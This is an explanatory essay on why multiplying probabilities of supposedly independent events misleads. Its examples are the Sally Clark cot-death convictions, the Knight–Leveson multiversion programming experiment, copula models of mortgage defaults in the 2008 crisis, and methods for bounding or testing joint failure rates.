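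A further error makes even one in a million sound damning. Some newspapers reported the 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, a mistake the Royal Statistical Society (2001) called the prosecutor's fallacy. The figure was an estimate of how often two babies in such a family die of SIDS, but the jury needed to know how likely SIDS was as the explanation, given that two babies had died. To judge that, they had to compare the probabilities of two rare events, a double case of SIDS and a double murder.

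Dawid showed how much the comparison matters by applying Meadow's SIDS calculation to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a probability of about 1 in 2.2 billion for two murders. If SIDS and murder were the only possible explanations, two SIDS deaths would then be 29 times as likely as two murders, and the probability of innocence would be 97% before considering the medical evidence.

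Dawid didn't want the court to use that figure, because it assumes independence too. A parent who has killed one child may be much more likely than other parents to kill another. If such a parent is 100 times as likely to do so, and the SIDS risk for a second child is 3.5 times the usual one, the two explanations are about equally likely. So correcting for dependence under only one explanation can mislead as much as ignoring it under both.

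Counting families in which two babies died avoids the need to multiply probabilities. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* describes a study of families who had already lost a child. Researchers identified 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two families in which both deaths were probably homicides. These counts suggest that most such pairs of deaths are natural, although the numbers are small and investigators may have misclassified some deaths. Medical evidence in a particular case could still outweigh the counts.

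Clark spent more than three years in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in January 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that Harry might have died of an infection. Kay added that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. He also pointed out that the health service ran a programme to support parents after a cot death, which would have been a waste of effort if the risk of a second death had been as low as Meadow's figure implied.

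### Twenty-seven separately written programs

Running a program on three computers protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because all three have the same mistake. In the 1970s the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis and others developed a remedy called N-version programming. Several people or teams separately write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer given by a majority of the programs. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

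In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

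Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed only about 700 times in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

The counts also show how much a voting system would have gained:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
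| One program, on average | about 700 |
| Two or more of three programs, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Two or more of three programs, as observed | about 37 |

Voting would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, compared with more than 600 times if the failures had been independent.

The students had not copied from one another, but some had made similar mistakes. For example, several compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but could give the wrong answer at the limited precision the program used.

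Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. If two programs come from separate programmers, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

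The first term is the probability of joint failure under independence, so the failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause trouble and the other 1% each make a tenth of all programs fail. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and two programs fail together on one in 10,000, as with the valves, except that here the shared cause is the difficulty of the input.

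Avižienis and his colleagues objected that the students were inexperienced, the programs small and the development process less rigorous than N-version programming requires. These are good reasons not to apply the factor of 19 to an aircraft's control system. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that the method was useless. They added that their critics' own experiments had also used students and found faults that several programs shared.

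The reply seems right. An engineer can't use the experiment to estimate how strongly failures will be correlated in another system, but anyone who multiplies failure rates needs evidence that the correlation is close to zero. In a later experiment sponsored by NASA, 60 programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace program, and again the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

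Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that all the programmers find the same inputs difficult. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if two teams use different methods, and the inputs that are difficult for one method are easy for the other, their programs could fail together even less often than programs that fail independently. Designers can try to achieve this by requiring different algorithms, but they still have to test whether it worked.

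### Mortgages that default together

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of American mortgages and sold claims on the payments in slices called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first. Investors in the top tranche lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted, so its safety depended on how likely borrowers were to default together.

In 2000 the financial analyst David X. Li proposed using a tool called a Gaussian copula to turn separate default probabilities into a joint one. In a simple version, each borrower has a score

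√ρ M + √(1 − ρ) Z,

where M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Z is the borrower's own luck. M and every borrower's Z are independent draws from the same standard bell curve. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets to match the default probability p. The number ρ is the correlation between two borrowers' scores. Once M is known, the defaults are independent.

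In a very large pool, the probability that more than a fraction x of the borrowers default is

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ],

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose each borrower has a 5% chance of default and the top slice loses money if more than 20% default:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that the top slice loses money |
|---|---|
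| 0 | effectively zero |
| 0.05 | 1 in 8,900 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 23 |

The average number of defaults is the same in every row. Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.2 makes a loss on the top slice about 200 times as likely.

Analysts and rating agencies did not assume that ρ was zero, but they had little evidence about what it would be if house prices fell nationwide, because most of their data came from years when prices rose. Falling prices hit many borrowers at once. While prices are rising, an owner who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan, but not if the house is worth less than the debt. American house prices fell by about a quarter after 2006.

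Banks made the problem worse by slicing twice. They collected middle slices from many pools into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and sold top slices of those. Suppose a CDO holds slices from 100 large pools, each slice has a 2.3% chance of failing, and the CDO's top slice loses money if at least 20 of them fail. If the pools were independent, the probability of a loss would be less than one in a trillion. If every pool follows the model above with ρ = 0.2 and the same M, the slices all fail together or not at all, so the top slice also has a 2.3% chance of losing money and the second round of slicing adds no protection.

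Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave CDOs with its highest rating, AAA, a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted. Mortgage-backed securities that had been sliced only once did much better. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) calculates that those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2011) estimates that total write-downs on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities were 65% of the amount issued. The 65% includes the lower slices as well as the AAA ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.3%, but the contrast is what one would expect if CDOs relied more heavily on pools not failing together.

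Lenders had also made riskier loans than the models allowed for. If each borrower's default probability in the example rises from 5% to 12% while ρ stays at 0.05, the top slice's chance of a loss rises from 1 in 8,900 to 1 in 18. The crisis can't show how much of the error came from the assumed correlation and how much from the assumed default probabilities, because the millions of pooled mortgages shared one national housing market and so provided only one observation of M.

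### Estimating a joint probability without assuming independence

A modeller can include the common cause explicitly, as in the beta-factor model and Li's copula, but must then estimate how often the cause occurs and how strongly it affects each part. These estimates can be poor, so it is safer to calculate the result for a range of values. For the valves, a beta of 1% gives a joint failure about once in 91,000 uses, and a beta of 10% about once in 9,920. If the boiler would be acceptably safe at either figure, its owner doesn't need to know which is right. The calculation can still mislead if the range leaves out the cause's worst state, as happened in the American mortgage market.

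It is also possible to put limits on a joint probability without knowing anything about the dependence. Both events can't happen more often than the rarer one does, so

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

For the valves, this gives at most one joint failure in 1,000 uses. That limit is a thousand times the rate expected if the valves failed independently. Adding a third valve wouldn't lower the limit if it were unknown how its failures depended on those of the other two.

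Limits are far more useful for the probability that at least one event happens, which can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. If a machine has 20 essential parts and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1 in 500, however the failures are related. Assuming independence would give almost the same answer, so there is little reason to assume it.

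Partial knowledge can tighten the limit on a joint failure. The rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

holds whether or not the events are independent. If the owner needs joint failures to be rarer than one in 100,000, it is enough to show that when one valve fails, the other works at least 99 times in 100. Engineers can investigate that by looking at past failures. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, examining 29 failures of one valve gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one in which the other failed too. In the Clark case, the equivalent question was how often a baby dies of SIDS when a brother or sister already has.

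Testing the whole system measures the joint probability directly, but it takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that both valves fail together less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 uses without a joint failure. Showing that they do so less than once in a million uses takes about three million. Testing each valve separately 3,000 times without a failure would show that each fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Those 6,000 tests would support a joint failure rate below one in a million only if the valves are assumed to fail independently.

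Even a long series of joint tests can miss a shared cause that was absent from all of them. Emergency generators can start in every routine test on dry ground and still fail together in a flood. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami of March 2011 left only one of 13 emergency generators able to supply power. Testers therefore also need to create the conditions that could affect every part at once. They can cut the power, overheat the room, give all the programs the inputs that programmers find hardest, or recalculate every pool of mortgages with the same large fall in house prices.
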